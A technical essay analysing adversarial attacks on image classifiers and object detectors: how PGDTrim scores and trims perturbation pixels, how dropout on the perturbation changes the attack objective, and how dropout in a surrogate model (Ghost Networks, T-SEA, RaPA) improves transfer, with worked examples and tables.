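*Data Banzhaf* (Wang and Jia, 2022) uses the kept mean minus the dropped mean to estimate the value of training examples. There, v(S) is the accuracy of a model trained on the examples in S. Every evaluation of v contributes to the estimate for every example. Comparing v with and without one example at a time is simpler, but it needs about n times as many evaluations to produce equally accurate estimates.

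Wang and Jia also proved that the Shapley value cannot equal a kept mean minus a dropped mean under any distribution of masks. An attacker therefore can't turn PGDTrim's scores into Shapley values by drawing the masks from a different distribution. *Approximating the Shapley Value without Marginal Contributions* (2023) solves this problem by weighting the sets that contain a player differently from the sets that don't.

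The Banzhaf value was also more stable than the Shapley value when v was noisy. Wang and Jia repeatedly valued the same set of images, using different random seeds for training, and compared the rankings. The average rank correlation between runs was about 0.86 for the Banzhaf value and 0.04 for the Shapley value. A deterministic classifier has no such noise, so this advantage would matter only to an attacker whose target gives varying outputs for the same input.

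### Why the score is right when contributions add up

Suppose each pixel j adds a fixed amount aⱼ to the loss, regardless of which other pixels are kept. Then v(S) is v(∅) plus the contributions of the pixels in S. Let A be the sum of all n contributions, and let every mask keep exactly k pixels.

If a mask keeps pixel i, it has k − 1 places left for the other n − 1 pixels, so each of them survives with probability (k − 1)/(n − 1). The masked average is therefore

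mᵢ⁺ = v(∅) + aᵢ + (k − 1)/(n − 1) · (A − aᵢ)

Collecting the terms with aᵢ gives

mᵢ⁺ = v(∅) + (k − 1)/(n − 1) · A + (n − k)/(n − 1) · aᵢ

Only the last term differs between pixels, and its factor is positive whenever the attack removes at least one pixel. A pixel that contributes more therefore scores higher. Because the contributions are additive, the k pixels with the highest scores are the best set of k.

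When the attack goes from 512 pixels to 256, the factor is 256/511, so the scores are about half as far apart as the contributions. With independent masks, the factor is 1 − q, and the same conclusion holds.

### A failure when pixels interact

Real networks don't add up contributions in this way, and the ranking can fail even in a small example. Let pixels A, B, C and D contribute 3, 2, 1 and 0 to the loss, and let C and D add another 3 when both are present. The loss without any perturbation is zero, and the attack may keep two pixels.

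The loss is 5 for A and B, 4 for A and C, 3 for A and D, 3 for B and C, 2 for B and D, and 4 for C and D. Each pixel's score in the top row of the table is the average loss over the three pairs that contain it.

| Score | A | B | C | D | Pixels kept | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Masked average | 4 | 3.33 | 3.67 | 3 | A and C | 4 |
| Shapley value | 3 | 2 | 2.5 | 1.5 | A and C | 4 |
| Removing one pixel | 3 | 2 | 4 | 3 | C, with A or D | 4 |

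The best pair is A and B, with a loss of 5, but ranking pixels by any of the three scores doesn't select it. Pixel C's score includes the bonus from combining it with D, but the trim then removes D, and the bonus with it. The Banzhaf values are the same as the Shapley values here. Gradient times perturbation gives the same scores as removing one pixel if the bonus grows in proportion to both changes.

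Once the bonus exceeds 4, C and D become the best pair, but D still scores lower than A until the bonus exceeds 6. The masked average selects the wrong pair, A and C, for every bonus between 2 and 6.

Smaller trims reduce this kind of error. With independent masks, a bonus of w for keeping both pixels of a pair adds q·w to each pixel's kept-minus-dropped difference, because the other pixel is present with probability q. That is half the bonus at a keep probability of one half, and 87.5% of it at PGDTrim's last trim, from 256 pixels to 224. The other pixel is also much more likely to survive that last trim.

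### How much 1,000 masks can reveal

The proof and the example average over every possible mask, but PGDTrim samples 1,000. A calculation gives a rough estimate of the resulting error but does not replace an experiment on a real network.

Let s be the standard deviation of the loss across masks. Of 1,000 half-size masks, about 500 keep a given pixel and 500 drop it. The standard error of the kept-minus-dropped difference is therefore about

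√( s²/500 + s²/500 ) ≈ 0.063s

For comparison, suppose each mask entry is an independent fair coin flip and every pixel adds the same amount c to the loss. Each pixel then adds c²/4 to the variance of the loss, so s² = n·c²/4 and c = 2s/√n. For 32,768 pixels, c is about 0.011s, and for 512 it is about 0.088s. With 32,768 pixels, one pixel's contribution is less than a fifth of the standard error.

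PGDTrim's masks all keep the same number of pixels, so equal contributions would produce the same loss every time and s would be zero. Here s depends on how much the contributions vary between pixels. Their standard deviation is also about 2s/√n if the loss is additive, so a pixel one standard deviation above the average now leads an average pixel by 0.011s. The ratio of this lead to the standard error is √(1,000/n), whatever the value of s. The attack needs about as many masks as pixels to make the lead equal to the standard error.

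The table applies this to the seven trims that halve the number of pixels. It assumes an additive loss and contributions that follow a normal distribution. The third column gives the share of the truly stronger half of the pixels that the trim keeps. A random choice would keep 50%. The last column gives the trim's improvement in loss over a random choice, as a percentage of the improvement that a perfect ranking would bring.

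| Pixels before the trim | Lead of a pixel one standard deviation above average | Stronger half kept | Share of the possible improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32,768 | 0.011s | 56% | 17% |
| 16,384 | 0.016s | 58% | 24% |
| 8,192 | 0.022s | 61% | 33% |
| 4,096 | 0.031s | 65% | 44% |
| 2,048 | 0.044s | 69% | 57% |
| 1,024 | 0.063s | 75% | 70% |
| 512 | 0.088s | 80% | 81% |

Early trims can therefore single out only unusually strong pixels. At 32,768 pixels, one three standard deviations above the average survives about 70% of the time, and one ten above survives about 96%. The scores still help at that stage because a slight preference for better pixels adds up over 16,384 choices. Early mistakes may also do less harm, since many good pixels remain and the attack optimises them again.

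On these assumptions, moving masks from the early trims to the late ones would improve PGDTrim. Cutting the number of masks from 1,000 to 100 at 32,768 pixels would lower the share of stronger pixels kept from 56% to 52%, while raising it to 5,000 at 512 pixels would increase that share from 80% to 90%. Scoring blocks of adjacent pixels, as RISE does with its grid, could also help in the early trims, but only if neighbouring pixels contribute similar amounts.

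A different estimator could also use the same masks more efficiently. When the loss is additive, all the noise in a pixel's score comes from the other pixels that share its masks. Covert and colleagues show that fitting an additive model to v by least squares, with equal weight on every set, gives the Banzhaf values. Fitting this model to the sampled masks would account for all the pixels at once. For 512 pixels and an additive loss, 1,000 masks would normally be enough to recover the differences between contributions exactly. For 32,768 pixels, the fit has far more unknowns than masks, so it has no unique solution without further assumptions.

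### Published error bounds

Wang and Jia proved a bound on the number of masks their estimator needs when the masks are fair-coin and v takes values between 0 and 1. On the order of log(n/η)/ε² masks are enough to estimate all n Banzhaf values to within ε, with a failure probability of at most η. When the estimates are that accurate, they correctly order any two pixels whose Banzhaf values differ by at least 2ε.

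The number of pixels appears only inside the logarithm, so with η at 5%, going from 512 pixels to 32,768 raises the required number of masks by less than half. The requirement grows much faster in the calculation above because the differences between pixels shrink as the number of pixels grows, whereas the bound holds ε fixed. For the same s, the differences are eight times smaller among 32,768 pixels than among 512, and an ε eight times smaller takes 64 times as many masks.

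Estimating Shapley values by sampling takes more computation. Maleki, Tran-Thanh and colleagues (2013), in *Bounding the Estimation Error of Sampling-based Shapley Value Approximation*, showed that r²·ln(2/η)/(2ε²) random orders are enough to estimate one player's value to within ε with a failure probability of at most η, where r is the range of that player's marginal contributions. They wanted a guarantee for finite samples because an earlier bound by Castro and colleagues relied on a normal approximation that becomes exact only as the sample grows without limit. For an error of 5% of r and a failure probability of 5%, the formula gives 738 orders. The attacker can reuse each order for every pixel, but has to run the network once for each pixel in it. With 512 pixels, that is about 378,000 forward passes. One of PGDTrim's scoring steps takes 1,000, but without the same guarantee.

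*Shapley Context Pruning* (2026), which uses sampled Shapley values to prune context, gives a similar bound that holds for all players at once. It replaces ln(2/η) with ln(2n/η), which requires only modestly more orders. The bound also includes a term for the error from using a trained approximation of v.

### Shapley values of perturbation pixels

In *Interpreting Attributions and Interactions of Adversarial Attacks*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2021) estimated Shapley values for the pixels of a finished perturbation. Their attacks were targeted, so they defined v(S) as the network's score for the target class minus its score for the true class when the perturbation is present only on the pixels in S.

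To avoid a separate forward pass for each pixel in each order, the method divides every pixel's change into K equal parts and treats each part as a player. Adding one small part changes v by roughly the gradient times the size of the part. The method draws a random set of parts, applies it to the image, computes the gradient there and multiplies it by the pixel changes. It repeats this T times for each possible set size and averages the results. Because the average covers many incomplete perturbations, the result no longer depends on the gradient at a single point.

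One backward pass computes the gradient for every pixel, but the number of passes still grows as n·K·T. To reduce n, Wang and colleagues treated each block of 4 by 4 pixels as one player. A 224 by 224 pixel image has 3,136 such blocks, so the method would need 3,136 gradient computations even with K and T both equal to 1.

They then grouped strongly interacting blocks into components and compared ordinary networks with networks trained on adversarial examples. In the adversarially trained networks, 79% to 90% of the components lay mainly on the object, compared with 56% to 69% in the ordinary ones. The adversarially trained networks also had a larger share of components that worked mainly by lowering the score of the true class. Both differences appeared in all six comparisons, across three networks and two datasets. Wang and colleagues aimed to explain attacks and did not use the values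 to delete pixels, so their results don't show whether Shapley values would trim a perturbation better than masked averages.

In a separate experiment, Wang and colleagues divided each image into 8 by 8 regions and reran the attack for every sampled set of regions, allowing changes only inside that set. A region's Shapley value then reflects how much being able to change it reduces the size of the perturbation the attack needs. They compared the maps for L2 and L∞ attacks with an overlap measure that equals 1 for identical maps. The maps of Shapley values had an average overlap of 0.68 to 0.76, depending on the network and dataset. Maps of the perturbation's size overlapped less, at 0.47 to 0.67. In one photograph of a girl, the L∞ perturbation covered the whole image evenly, but the important regions were mostly on the face. Deleting the smallest changes could therefore remove useful pixels.

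### When the other pixels change afterwards

To save computation, Nemcovsky and colleagues score the pixels with their current changes, although the attack optimises the survivors again after each trim. This shortcut can fail when a pixel's current change suits partners that the trim removes. Take four pixels P, Q, R and T, whose changes p, q, r and t can lie anywhere between −1 and 1, and let the loss be

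5 + 2.5p − 3q + 2r + 2t + 2qr + 2qt

If only Q changes, the loss is highest at q = −1. But when r and t are both 1, the last two terms outweigh the −3q, and the loss is highest at q = 1. The strongest full perturbation therefore sets all four changes to 1, which gives a loss of 12.5.

Suppose the attack may keep only one pixel. With the current changes, the loss is 7.5 if it keeps P, 7 if it keeps R or T, and 2 if it keeps Q. The attack keeps P, and optimising P again cannot raise the loss above 7.5. If it had kept Q, PGD could have reversed Q's change and raised the loss to 8. If the attack may keep two pixels, the masked averages favour R and T, which reach a loss of 9, but P and Q could reach 10.5 if PGD reversed Q's change.

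Dropout during the optimisation can prevent this error. If each pixel survives with probability one quarter, R and T are usually absent when Q is present, and the average gradient pushes q towards −1. Q would then score highest when the attack keeps one pixel. But Dropout-PGD returns the candidate with the highest unmasked loss, which is 12.5 for q = 1 and 10.5 for q = −1. If the search produces both candidates, it returns q = 1, which leads to the wrong choice.

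Wang and colleagues' two kinds of map allow a limited comparison on real images. The pixel maps show how much a fixed perturbation changes the network's scores, while the regional maps show the size of the perturbation found by running the attack again. In most of their examples, both maps identified similar regions, such as a dog's head or a horse's body, but they disagreed for a potted plant. Optimising again may not be the reason for the disagreement, because the maps also measure different quantities.

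A direct test would be to rerun PGD on each sampled mask and compare the new ranking with PGDTrim's. At 100 steps per mask, and counting a backward pass as two forward passes, a single trim with 1,000 masks would take the equivalent of 300,000 forward passes. That is too slow for a practical attack but feasible for an experiment on a few images.

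## How dropout on the perturbation changes the attack objective

PGDTrim starts applying random masks before it scores any pixels, while PGD is still optimising the perturbation. These masks change the quantity the attack maximises. This matters beyond PGDTrim because some attacks that never delete pixels also apply dropout to the perturbation.

### The masked objective and its gradient

Write L(z) for the loss ℓ(f(z), y) on an image z. If each pixel's change survives independently with keep probability q, the attack no longer maximises L(x + δ) but

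F(δ) = E[ L(x + B⊙δ) ]

A pixel's change affects the loss only under the masks that keep it, so

∂F/∂δᵢ = q · E[ ∂L/∂xᵢ | pixel i kept ]

where ∂L/∂xᵢ is the derivative at the masked image x + B⊙δ. The factor q is the same for every pixel and PGD uses only the sign of the gradient, so q does not change the direction of a step. The average can change it. Plain PGD computes a pixel's derivative with all the other changes in place, while the gradient of F averages that derivative over random subsets of them.

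### What the average smooths and what it favours

With only one perturbed pixel, F(δ) = q·L(x + δ) + (1 − q)·L(x), so F has the same sharp peaks as the loss, only lower. Smoothing therefore depends on having many perturbed pixels.

Suppose a perturbation changes 100 pixels by 0.1 each, and the loss depends only on the total change. With a keep probability of one half, the total varies between masks, with a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 0.5. If the loss has a ripple that repeats each time the total grows by 1, averaging over masks removes more than 99% of the ripple's height. Averaging removes only about 1% of the height of a wave that repeats every 20.

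This can help PGD, because a small ripple can have a steep slope. If the ripple moves the loss up and down by 0.1, its slope reaches 0.63, enough to reverse the gradient of a steady rise with slope 0.3. In F, the rise has a slope of 0.15, and the ripple's slope stays below 0.01.

The average also favours perturbations that still work with pixels missing. The total damage is the sum of what single pixels do alone, what pairs add to that, what groups of three add to the pairs, and so on. A group of k pixels survives a mask with probability qᵏ. If V₁ is the total contribution of single pixels, V₂ the total that pairs add, and so on, then exactly

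F = L(x) + q·V₁ + q²·V₂ + q³·V₃ + …

At a keep probability of one half, single pixels count for half their contribution, pairs for a quarter, and groups of five for about 3%. At 0.875, which PGDTrim uses for its last trim, groups of five count for 51%.

Ordinary PGD tends to build up such groups. Wang, Ren and colleagues (2020) showed in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting and Boosting Adversarial Transferability* that attacks with many steps generally produce stronger interactions between pixels than a single step of similar total size. To measure the average interaction, they took the damage lost when one pixel is removed from the full perturbation and subtracted the damage that pixel does alone. If F uses the same measure of damage, the average interaction is the slope of F with respect to q at q = 1 minus its slope at q = 0, with the difference divided by n(n − 1). In their experiments,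 perturbations with weaker interactions also transferred better between networks.

Masking the whole altered image has a similar rationale. *Improving the Transferability of Adversarial Examples with New Iteration Framework* (2021) treats such a mask as a defence that removes part of the adversarial signal, so the attack has to find a perturbation that works despite the mask. But this mask also removes parts of the original image.

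### The second-order expansion

For a smooth loss, a Taylor expansion shows how F differs from L. On average, a mask leaves the perturbation qδ. The deviation from this average at pixel i is

dᵢ = (Bᵢ − q)·δᵢ

It has mean zero and variance q(1 − q)δᵢ². Expanding the loss around x + qδ gives

L(x + B⊙δ) ≈ L(x + qδ) + Σ dᵢ·∂L/∂xᵢ + ½ ΣΣ dᵢdⱼ·∂²L/∂xᵢ∂xⱼ

The first sum averages to zero. In the double sum, the terms for two different pixels also average to zero because the mask entries are independent. That leaves

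F(δ) ≈ L(x + qδ) + ½q(1 − q) · Σ δᵢ²·∂²L/∂xᵢ²

with the second derivatives at x + qδ. The formula is exact if the loss is quadratic.

*Dropout Training as Adaptive Regularization* (Wager, Wang and Liang, 2013) used the same expansion for dropout on the input features of generalised linear models, such as logistic regression. *The Implicit and Explicit Regularization Effects of Dropout* (Wei, Kakade and Ma, 2020) extended it to the hidden layers of deep networks. Both papers rescale the surviving values, so they expand around the unmasked input or activations. Without rescaling, the expansion should be centred on x + qδ. *PerNodeDrop* (Omathil, 2025) expands around the full weights even for unscaled masks of zeros and ones, which shrink the weights on average. The same mistake in the linear example from the first section would give an average loss of 14 instead of 12.

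Pairs of pixels do not appear in the second-order term, but they do affect L(x + qδ). If H is the matrix of second derivatives at x and the loss is quadratic, then

F(δ) = L(x) + q·Σ δᵢ·∂L/∂xᵢ + ½q·Σ δᵢ²Hᵢᵢ + ½q²·Σ δᵢδⱼHᵢⱼ

where the last sum covers pairs of different pixels. *Proving Common Mechanisms Shared by Twelve Methods of Boosting Adversarial Transferability* (2022) derives δᵀHδ as the sum of the interactions inside a perturbation. Masks shrink the part of this sum that comes from different pixels by q², but everything else only by q.

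### The attacker maximises what training minimises

For the models that Wager and colleagues studied, the extra term is never negative. Training minimises the loss, so the term acts as a penalty on predictions that change a lot when features are missing. An attacker maximises the same term. Near a peak of the loss, the second derivatives are negative, so maximising the term favours a broad peak over a narrow one. This fits the usual argument that dropout makes a perturbation robust.

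Elsewhere the second derivatives can be positive. The attacker then gains from perturbations that are not robust, because their loss varies strongly between masks. Suppose two perturbations have the same loss at x + qδ, but the first gives that loss under every mask, while the second gives a much higher loss under some masks and a slightly lower loss under others. The second has the higher average loss, so the attacker chooses it.

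Many image classifiers use ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive inputs through unchanged. Such a network is piecewise linear. The second derivatives of its outputs are zero inside each linear piece and do not exist at the kinks between pieces. Cross-entropy adds some curvature of its own, but the second-order term still misses every kink that a mask crosses. For a single pixel, a finite difference gives the correct term:

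q·L(x + δ) + (1 − q)·L(x) − L(x + qδ)

For example, let the loss be zero until the pixel's change reaches 0.5 and then rise with slope 1. With δ = 1 and q = 0.4, the expansion uses the loss and its second derivative only at a change of 0.4. Both are zero there, so the expansion gives F = 0. The true value is 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2, and the finite difference is also 0.2.

The Taylor series can fail to converge even when the loss is smooth. Schluter (2019), in *On approximating dropout noise injection*, objected that dropout can change the input to a logistic loss by any amount, while the series converges only for limited changes. Schluter gives the limit as 2π, but for the logistic loss log(1 + eᶻ) it is √(z² + π²), or about 3.1 when the model assigns both labels equal probability. A two-term approximation can still be accurate when the full series would diverge, and Wager and colleagues found theirs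 close to the exact penalty for most of a training run on newsgroup posts.

The effect of dropout also depends on the number of perturbed pixels. Suppose a perturbation raises the log-odds of a wrong label by 20, with an equal contribution from each of n pixels. If dropout removes each pixel's perturbation independently with probability 1/2, the log-odds vary between masks with a standard deviation of 10/√n, which is about 0.04 for 50,176 pixels and 0.6 for 256. In this simple model, the second-order term almost vanishes for a dense perturbation, and F is nearly equal to L(x + qδ). The attack would then mostly just optimise a weaker copy of the perturbation. A real network may react more strongly, because dropping pixels independently also leaves a speckled pattern in the image.

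### High and low keep probabilities

As q approaches 1, F approaches the ordinary loss. Just below 1, masks rarely drop more than one pixel in a small perturbation, and

F(δ) ≈ L(x + δ) − (1 − q) · (sum of the drops in loss from removing each pixel in turn)

The attack therefore optimises almost the original objective, with a small penalty for relying on any one pixel.

As q approaches 0, almost every mask that keeps a pixel removes all the others. The attack then optimises each pixel as if it were the only change to the image. One pixel usually has little effect on the gradient, so at every step the attack computes nearly the gradient of the clean image. It ends up close to the fast gradient sign method, which PGD was meant to improve on.

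A low keep probability q can weaken the final attack, which uses the whole perturbation. Consider two black pixels that an attacker can only brighten. Brightening either one alone lowers the loss by 1, but brightening both raises it by 2. If the attacker brightens both, the average change in loss over the dropout masks is 4q² − 2q, which is positive only if q is above one half. At q = 0.4 the average is −0.16, so the masked attack leaves both pixels black. PGDTrim's schedule limits this problem by mostly keeping q at one half or more, and its last round of PGD uses no dropout.

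The PatchOut attack offers some evidence on the choice of q. *Towards Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Vision Transformers* (Wei, Chen and colleagues, 2021) introduced it for vision transformers, which divide an image into patches, here 196 patches of 16 by 16 pixels. Each step applies and updates the perturbation only on a new random set of patches, but the finished perturbation covers the whole image. Wei and colleagues made perturbations on one vision transformer and tested them on other networks. With 10 steps for each attack, PatchOut alone raised the average success rate from 27.0% to 34.9% on other vision transformers, from 10.6% to 12.6% on ordinary convolutional networks and from 5.5% to 7.1% on robustly trained ones.

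This experiment compares attacks with and without masks, which the PGDTrim experiments do not, and it gives both attacks the same number of gradient computations. But it measures success on other networks, so it does not show that masks help PGD raise the loss of the network it attacks.

Of the seven settings tested, from 10 to 196 patches per step, PatchOut worked best at 130, which is a keep probability of about 0.66. Very low settings produced weak attacks, which Wei and colleagues attribute to the limit of 10 steps. At 10 patches per step, a patch gets about half an update on average, and 59% of the patches never change. The test therefore can't separate the effect of a low keep probability on the objective from that of too few updates. At 130, a patch gets 6.6 updates on average, each a tenth of the allowed change, so PatchOut transferred better than it did with all 196 patches even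 though its changes were smaller on average.

### One mask per step or many

The gradient under a single mask is a correct estimate of the gradient of F on average, but a noisy one. Averaging over several masks reduces the noise. Let μ be the mean of a pixel's gradient over the masks that keep it, and σ its standard deviation. If n masks keep the pixel, the average has a standard deviation of σ/√n. If it is also roughly normal, it has the right sign with probability

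Φ( √n · |μ| / σ )

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. Masks that drop the pixel provide no information, so an attack needs about n/q masks in total.

The table assumes that μ/σ is 0.1 for every pixel. The third column gives the expected rise in F from one small step, as a share of the rise from a step with the exact gradient. The last column gives the total rise from 100 gradient computations that keep the pixel, in units of the rise from one step with the exact gradient, assuming the gradient stays constant.

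| Masks that keep the pixel, per step | Chance of the right sign | Progress per step | Progress from 100 computations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 54% | 8% | 8.0 steps |
| 10 | 62% | 25% | 2.5 steps |
| 100 | 84% | 68% | 0.7 steps |

For a fixed step size, many noisy steps achieve more than a few accurate ones. They are also almost as reliable. After 100 steps with one mask each, about 18% of pixels have moved in the wrong direction overall and 6% are back where they started. After one step with 100 masks, 16% have moved in the wrong direction. PGD can average over masks across steps instead of within each step, as long as the gradient changes slowly. Using more masks per step makes more sense when the attack has few steps left or when a wrong step is hard to undo.

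Noise can itself be useful. Wei, Kakade and Ma trained LSTMs, a type of recurrent network, to predict text and averaged the gradient over several dropout masks per step. This left the expected objective unchanged, but performance on held-out text got worse as the number of masks grew. Adding suitable noise to the averaged gradient restored performance. The effect disappeared with a much larger dataset, so they concluded that its importance depends on the amount of training data. An attack on a single known network has no held-out data to generalise to, so noise might help in this way only when the perturbation also has to work on other images or networks. Even then, more masks can help. *Bullseye Polytope* (2020), which attacks a model by poisoning its training data, reports an 8.5% higher success rate with three draws of network dropout per step than with one.

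### The sign of an average and the average of signs

The calculation for many single-mask steps relied on symmetric noise. If the noise is asymmetric, such steps can move a pixel in the wrong direction, however many the attack takes. Suppose a pixel's gradient is +0.1 under nine masks in ten and −2 under the tenth. The mean is 0.09 − 0.2 = −0.11, so F rises when the pixel's value falls. But the gradient is positive under 90% of masks, so over 100 single-mask steps the pixel moves up about 90 times and down about 10.

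Averaging the gradients before taking the sign corrects this. The average is negative with probability 10% for one mask, 65% for ten and 98% for 100. The normal formula would give 57%, 71% and 96%, which is far off for one mask but close for 100. Averaging the signs of 100 gradients would not help, because the result would still be close to +0.8.

Because Nemcovsky and colleagues use one mask per step, Dropout-PGD follows the sign that is more common across masks, which is not always the direction that raises F. Neither direction is necessarily better for the unmasked attack. The pixel in the example might have a strongly negative gradient only when some other important pixel is missing, and that other pixel may be present in the finished perturbation. Measuring how often the two signs disagree would take only a few hundred gradients per image and would show whether the difference matters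 in practice.

### Mask noise and Gaussian noise

Attackers can also smooth the loss by adding Gaussian noise ξ to the image. With a standard deviation of s at every pixel, the objective is

G(δ) = E[ L(x + δ + ξ) ] ≈ L(x + δ) + ½s² · Σ ∂²L/∂xᵢ²

The variance-reduced attack in Wang, Ren and colleagues' comparison follows the gradient of this average. Later experiments also test this kind of smoothing against defences with misleading gradients.

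Gaussian noise stays centred on the full perturbation δ and is equally strong at every pixel, whereas mask noise is centred on qδ, where q is the keep probability. The standard deviation of mask noise at pixel i is √(q(1 − q))·|δᵢ|, so there is no noise where the perturbation is zero. With q = 1/2 and pixel values from 0 to 1, the standard deviation is about 0.016 for a dense perturbation of 8/255 and 0.5 for a sparse pixel that goes from black to white.

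An attack that starts from the clean image therefore gets no smoothing on its first step, because every mask gives the same image. The gradient of F is then q times the ordinary gradient, so if that gradient is useless, averaging over masks cannot improve it. PGDTrim avoids this problem by starting from a random perturbation. But masks also never smooth the loss along pixels that the attack has already deleted, so they provide no information about whether to bring those pixels back.

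A masked image is always valid because each pixel takes either its original value or its perturbed value, whereas Gaussian noise can push values below black or above white. However, averaging the loss over Gaussian noise removes every kink. F is a weighted sum of at most 2ⁿ losses and can keep all their kinks, though they are usually weaker.

Wager and colleagues found a matching contrast in training. Gaussian noise penalises all of a logistic model's large weights in the same way, but dropout adds no penalty for a weight on examples where its feature is zero. A model trained with dropout can therefore keep large weights for rare but informative features. In a simulation with such features, dropout correctly classified 73% of the examples that contained them, compared with 66% for a standard penalty on large weights.

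The Gaussian alternative that Nemcovsky and colleagues propose for PGDTrim acts as a mask rather than as added noise. Its mean and variance match those of the zero-one mask, so the two objectives agree to second order. Any difference in performance would have to come from higher-order terms or kinks in the loss.

### Patch cutout in T-SEA

*T-SEA* (Huang, Chen et al., 2022) applies dropout to the perturbation to attack object detectors, which find and label the objects in an image. It optimises one square patch over 614 training images so that the patch hides any person it covers. Each training step has a 90% chance of painting a grey square over a random part of the patch, though the finished patch has no such square. The square's sides are 40% as long as the patch's, so it covers at most 16% of the patch. If any part of the square that falls outside the patch is cut off, the average covered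 across all training steps is about 12%, equivalent to a keep probability of 0.88.

Unlike B⊙δ, patch cutout replaces the missing part with grey instead of the original image, and it removes one block instead of scattered pixels. Neighbouring pixels almost always survive or disappear together, so cutout does little to discourage small groups of pixels that only work in combination, but it discourages the patch from relying on one area. In the second-order expansion, the mask entries for neighbouring pixels are correlated, so the terms for those pairs no longer average to zero.

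The ablation optimised the patch on the detector YOLO v5 and tested it on that detector and seven others. Results are reported as mean average precision, which measures how well the detections match those on the clean images. A detector scores 100 if the patch has no effect, and lower scores mean a stronger attack. ShakeDrop randomly rescales parts of the detector during the optimisation.

| Method | YOLO v5 | Average of the seven other detectors |
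|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 13.39 | 48.25 |
| Baseline with varied training images | 18.47 | 42.42 |
| Baseline with ShakeDrop | 12.54 | 39.40 |
| Baseline with patch cutout | 6.80 | 32.54 |
| Baseline with all three | 1.37 | 19.59 |

Cutout was the most effective single addition on both measures. It also strengthened the attack on the detector the attacker held, perhaps because it reduced overfitting to the training images and the patch had to work on new ones. PGDTrim optimises a separate perturbation for each image, so it could not benefit in this way.

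The size of the gain is uncertain because the first row may be mislabeled. Huang and colleagues label it as their improved baseline, which has a different learning-rate schedule and patch size from the older AdvPatch attack, but the row's two figures are identical to those they report elsewhere for AdvPatch. In a separate test with YOLO v2, the baseline improvements alone cut the average for the other detectors from 36.46 to 16.59. If the first row shows AdvPatch, some of the apparent benefit of cutout comes from those improvements. The comparison among cutout, ShakeDrop and varied images does not depend on that row, and cutout leads ShakeDrop by almost 7 points on the other detectors.

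## Dropout in the attacker's own model and transfer to other models

The T-SEA patch had to work on detectors the attacker did not have. To make attacks transfer like this, many attackers apply random masks to their own model, or to the image they feed it, so that this one surrogate behaves like many slightly different networks.

### Why perturbations fail on other networks

A perturbation that fools one network can have little effect on another. In *Improving the Transferability of Adversarial Examples with New Iteration Framework*, a ten-step attack much like PGD fooled the surrogate, Inception v3, on all 1,000 test images. The same altered images fooled Inception v4 only 31% of the time and ResNet-152 19% of the time.

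Part of a surrogate's gradient comes from features that most networks use, and part comes from chance details of its own training. Suppose that for one pixel the shared part is +0.2 and the part specific to the surrogate is −0.5. The total is −0.3, so PGD lowers the pixel, which is the wrong direction for other networks. If random masks vary the specific part so that it averages only −0.1, the mean gradient becomes +0.1 and PGD raises the pixel. But the masked versions all come from the same trained weights, and masks can't remove any peculiarities that all of them share.

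In *RaPA*, Su, Li and colleagues (2025) looked for such peculiarities in individual parameters. They ran seven existing targeted attacks on a ResNet-50 and removed the 0.5% of its parameters that mattered most to each adversarial example. The attacks' success rate on that network fell from about 98% to between 16% and 51%, whereas removing the least important 0.5% barely changed it. They concluded that perturbations rely too heavily on a few parameters, which other networks may lack.

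The test has a weakness, because removing important parameters also damages the network in general, and that damage alone may stop it from producing the attacker's chosen label. Su and colleagues also tried masking the most important parameters while making the perturbation, but this didn't help. An existing attack that randomly resizes the image had an average success rate of 42.0% on 16 target networks. Masking the top 0.001% of parameters gave 38.9%, and masking the top 1% gave 0.2%, so they turned to random masks.

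### Ghost Networks

Li, Bai and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Transferable Adversarial Examples via Ghost Networks*, were early users of dropout in the surrogate. A ghost network is the surrogate with one particular set of random changes to its internal signals. The attacker never trains or stores it. For networks without skip connections, the attack works as follows:

1. Insert a dropout layer at every block of the trained network.
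2. Draw a random mask for each of these layers, and divide the surviving activations by the keep probability.
3. Compute the gradient of the loss through this ghost network and take one attack step.
4. Draw new masks and repeat.

In preliminary experiments, switching on only the dropout layers that a network already had did not improve transfer. Li and colleagues therefore applied dropout throughout the network, but at low rates: 0.006 for Inception v3 and 0.012 for Inception v4. They chose the rates at which the network's accuracy fell by about 10%. Low rates are necessary because the damage builds up from layer to layer. A path through 20 dropout layers stays intact about 89% of the time at a rate of 0.006, but only about one time in a million at 0.5, the usual rate for hidden units in training.

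In residual networks, skip connections carry signals past each block. Li and colleagues multiplied these signals by random numbers near 1 instead of using dropout, so only their results for the two Inception networks measure the effect of dropout. The table shows the average success rate on networks other than the surrogate. The attack takes ten steps and uses momentum, which adds a running sum of earlier gradients to each step.

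| Networks attacked | Relative cost | Inception v3 as surrogate | Inception v4 as surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original network | 1 | 13.7% | 18.4% |
| One ghost network, kept for all steps | 1 | 5.6% | 7.2% |
| A new ghost network at each step | 1 | 17.6% | 22.4% |
| The same ten ghost networks at each step | 10 | 17.9% | 25.6% |
| Ten new ghost networks at each step | 10 | 28.3% | 37.4% |

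A single ghost network is a worse surrogate than the original, so the benefit comes from changing the masks. Using a new mask at each step adds about four percentage points with the same amount of computation. Using all ten ghost networks at every step takes ten times as much computation and adds little more, which fits the earlier calculation that PGD can average over masks across its steps. The largest gain comes from using 100 different ghost networks, but Li and colleagues did not give the attack on the original network the same amount of computation.

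They also compared ghost networks, made by randomly scaling the skip connections, with independently trained copies of ResNet-50. Attacking three trained copies together succeeded 46.8% of the time. One copy with 30 ghost networks reached 52.5%, and three copies with 30 ghost networks in total reached 54.3%. These averages appear to include the surrogate itself as one of nine targets. Training more copies therefore added little once the attacker had many ghost networks, at least when all the copies had the same architecture.

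### Feature importance from masked images

Wang, Guo and colleagues (2021), in *Feature Importance-aware Transferable Adversarial Attacks*, used masks on the image to decide which of the surrogate's internal features to attack. Let h(z) be the activations of one middle layer for an image z, and s(z) the network's score for the correct label. The attack first draws N masks for the original image x and adds up the gradients of the score with respect to the activations:

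w = Σ ∂s(Bₙ⊙x)/∂h, summed over n = 1, …, N and scaled to length 1

A feature with a large positive weight supports the correct label under most masks. The attack then looks for a perturbation that minimises

Σ wⱼ·hⱼ(x + δ)

where j runs over the features. This lowers features with positive weights and raises features with negative ones. The attack takes ten steps with momentum and may change each pixel value by up to 16 out of 255. It calculates the weights only once, from images without a perturbation, and uses no masks during the ten steps. The masks therefore don't test whether a perturbation survives the loss of pixels. They only filter out features whose importance depends on small details of the image.

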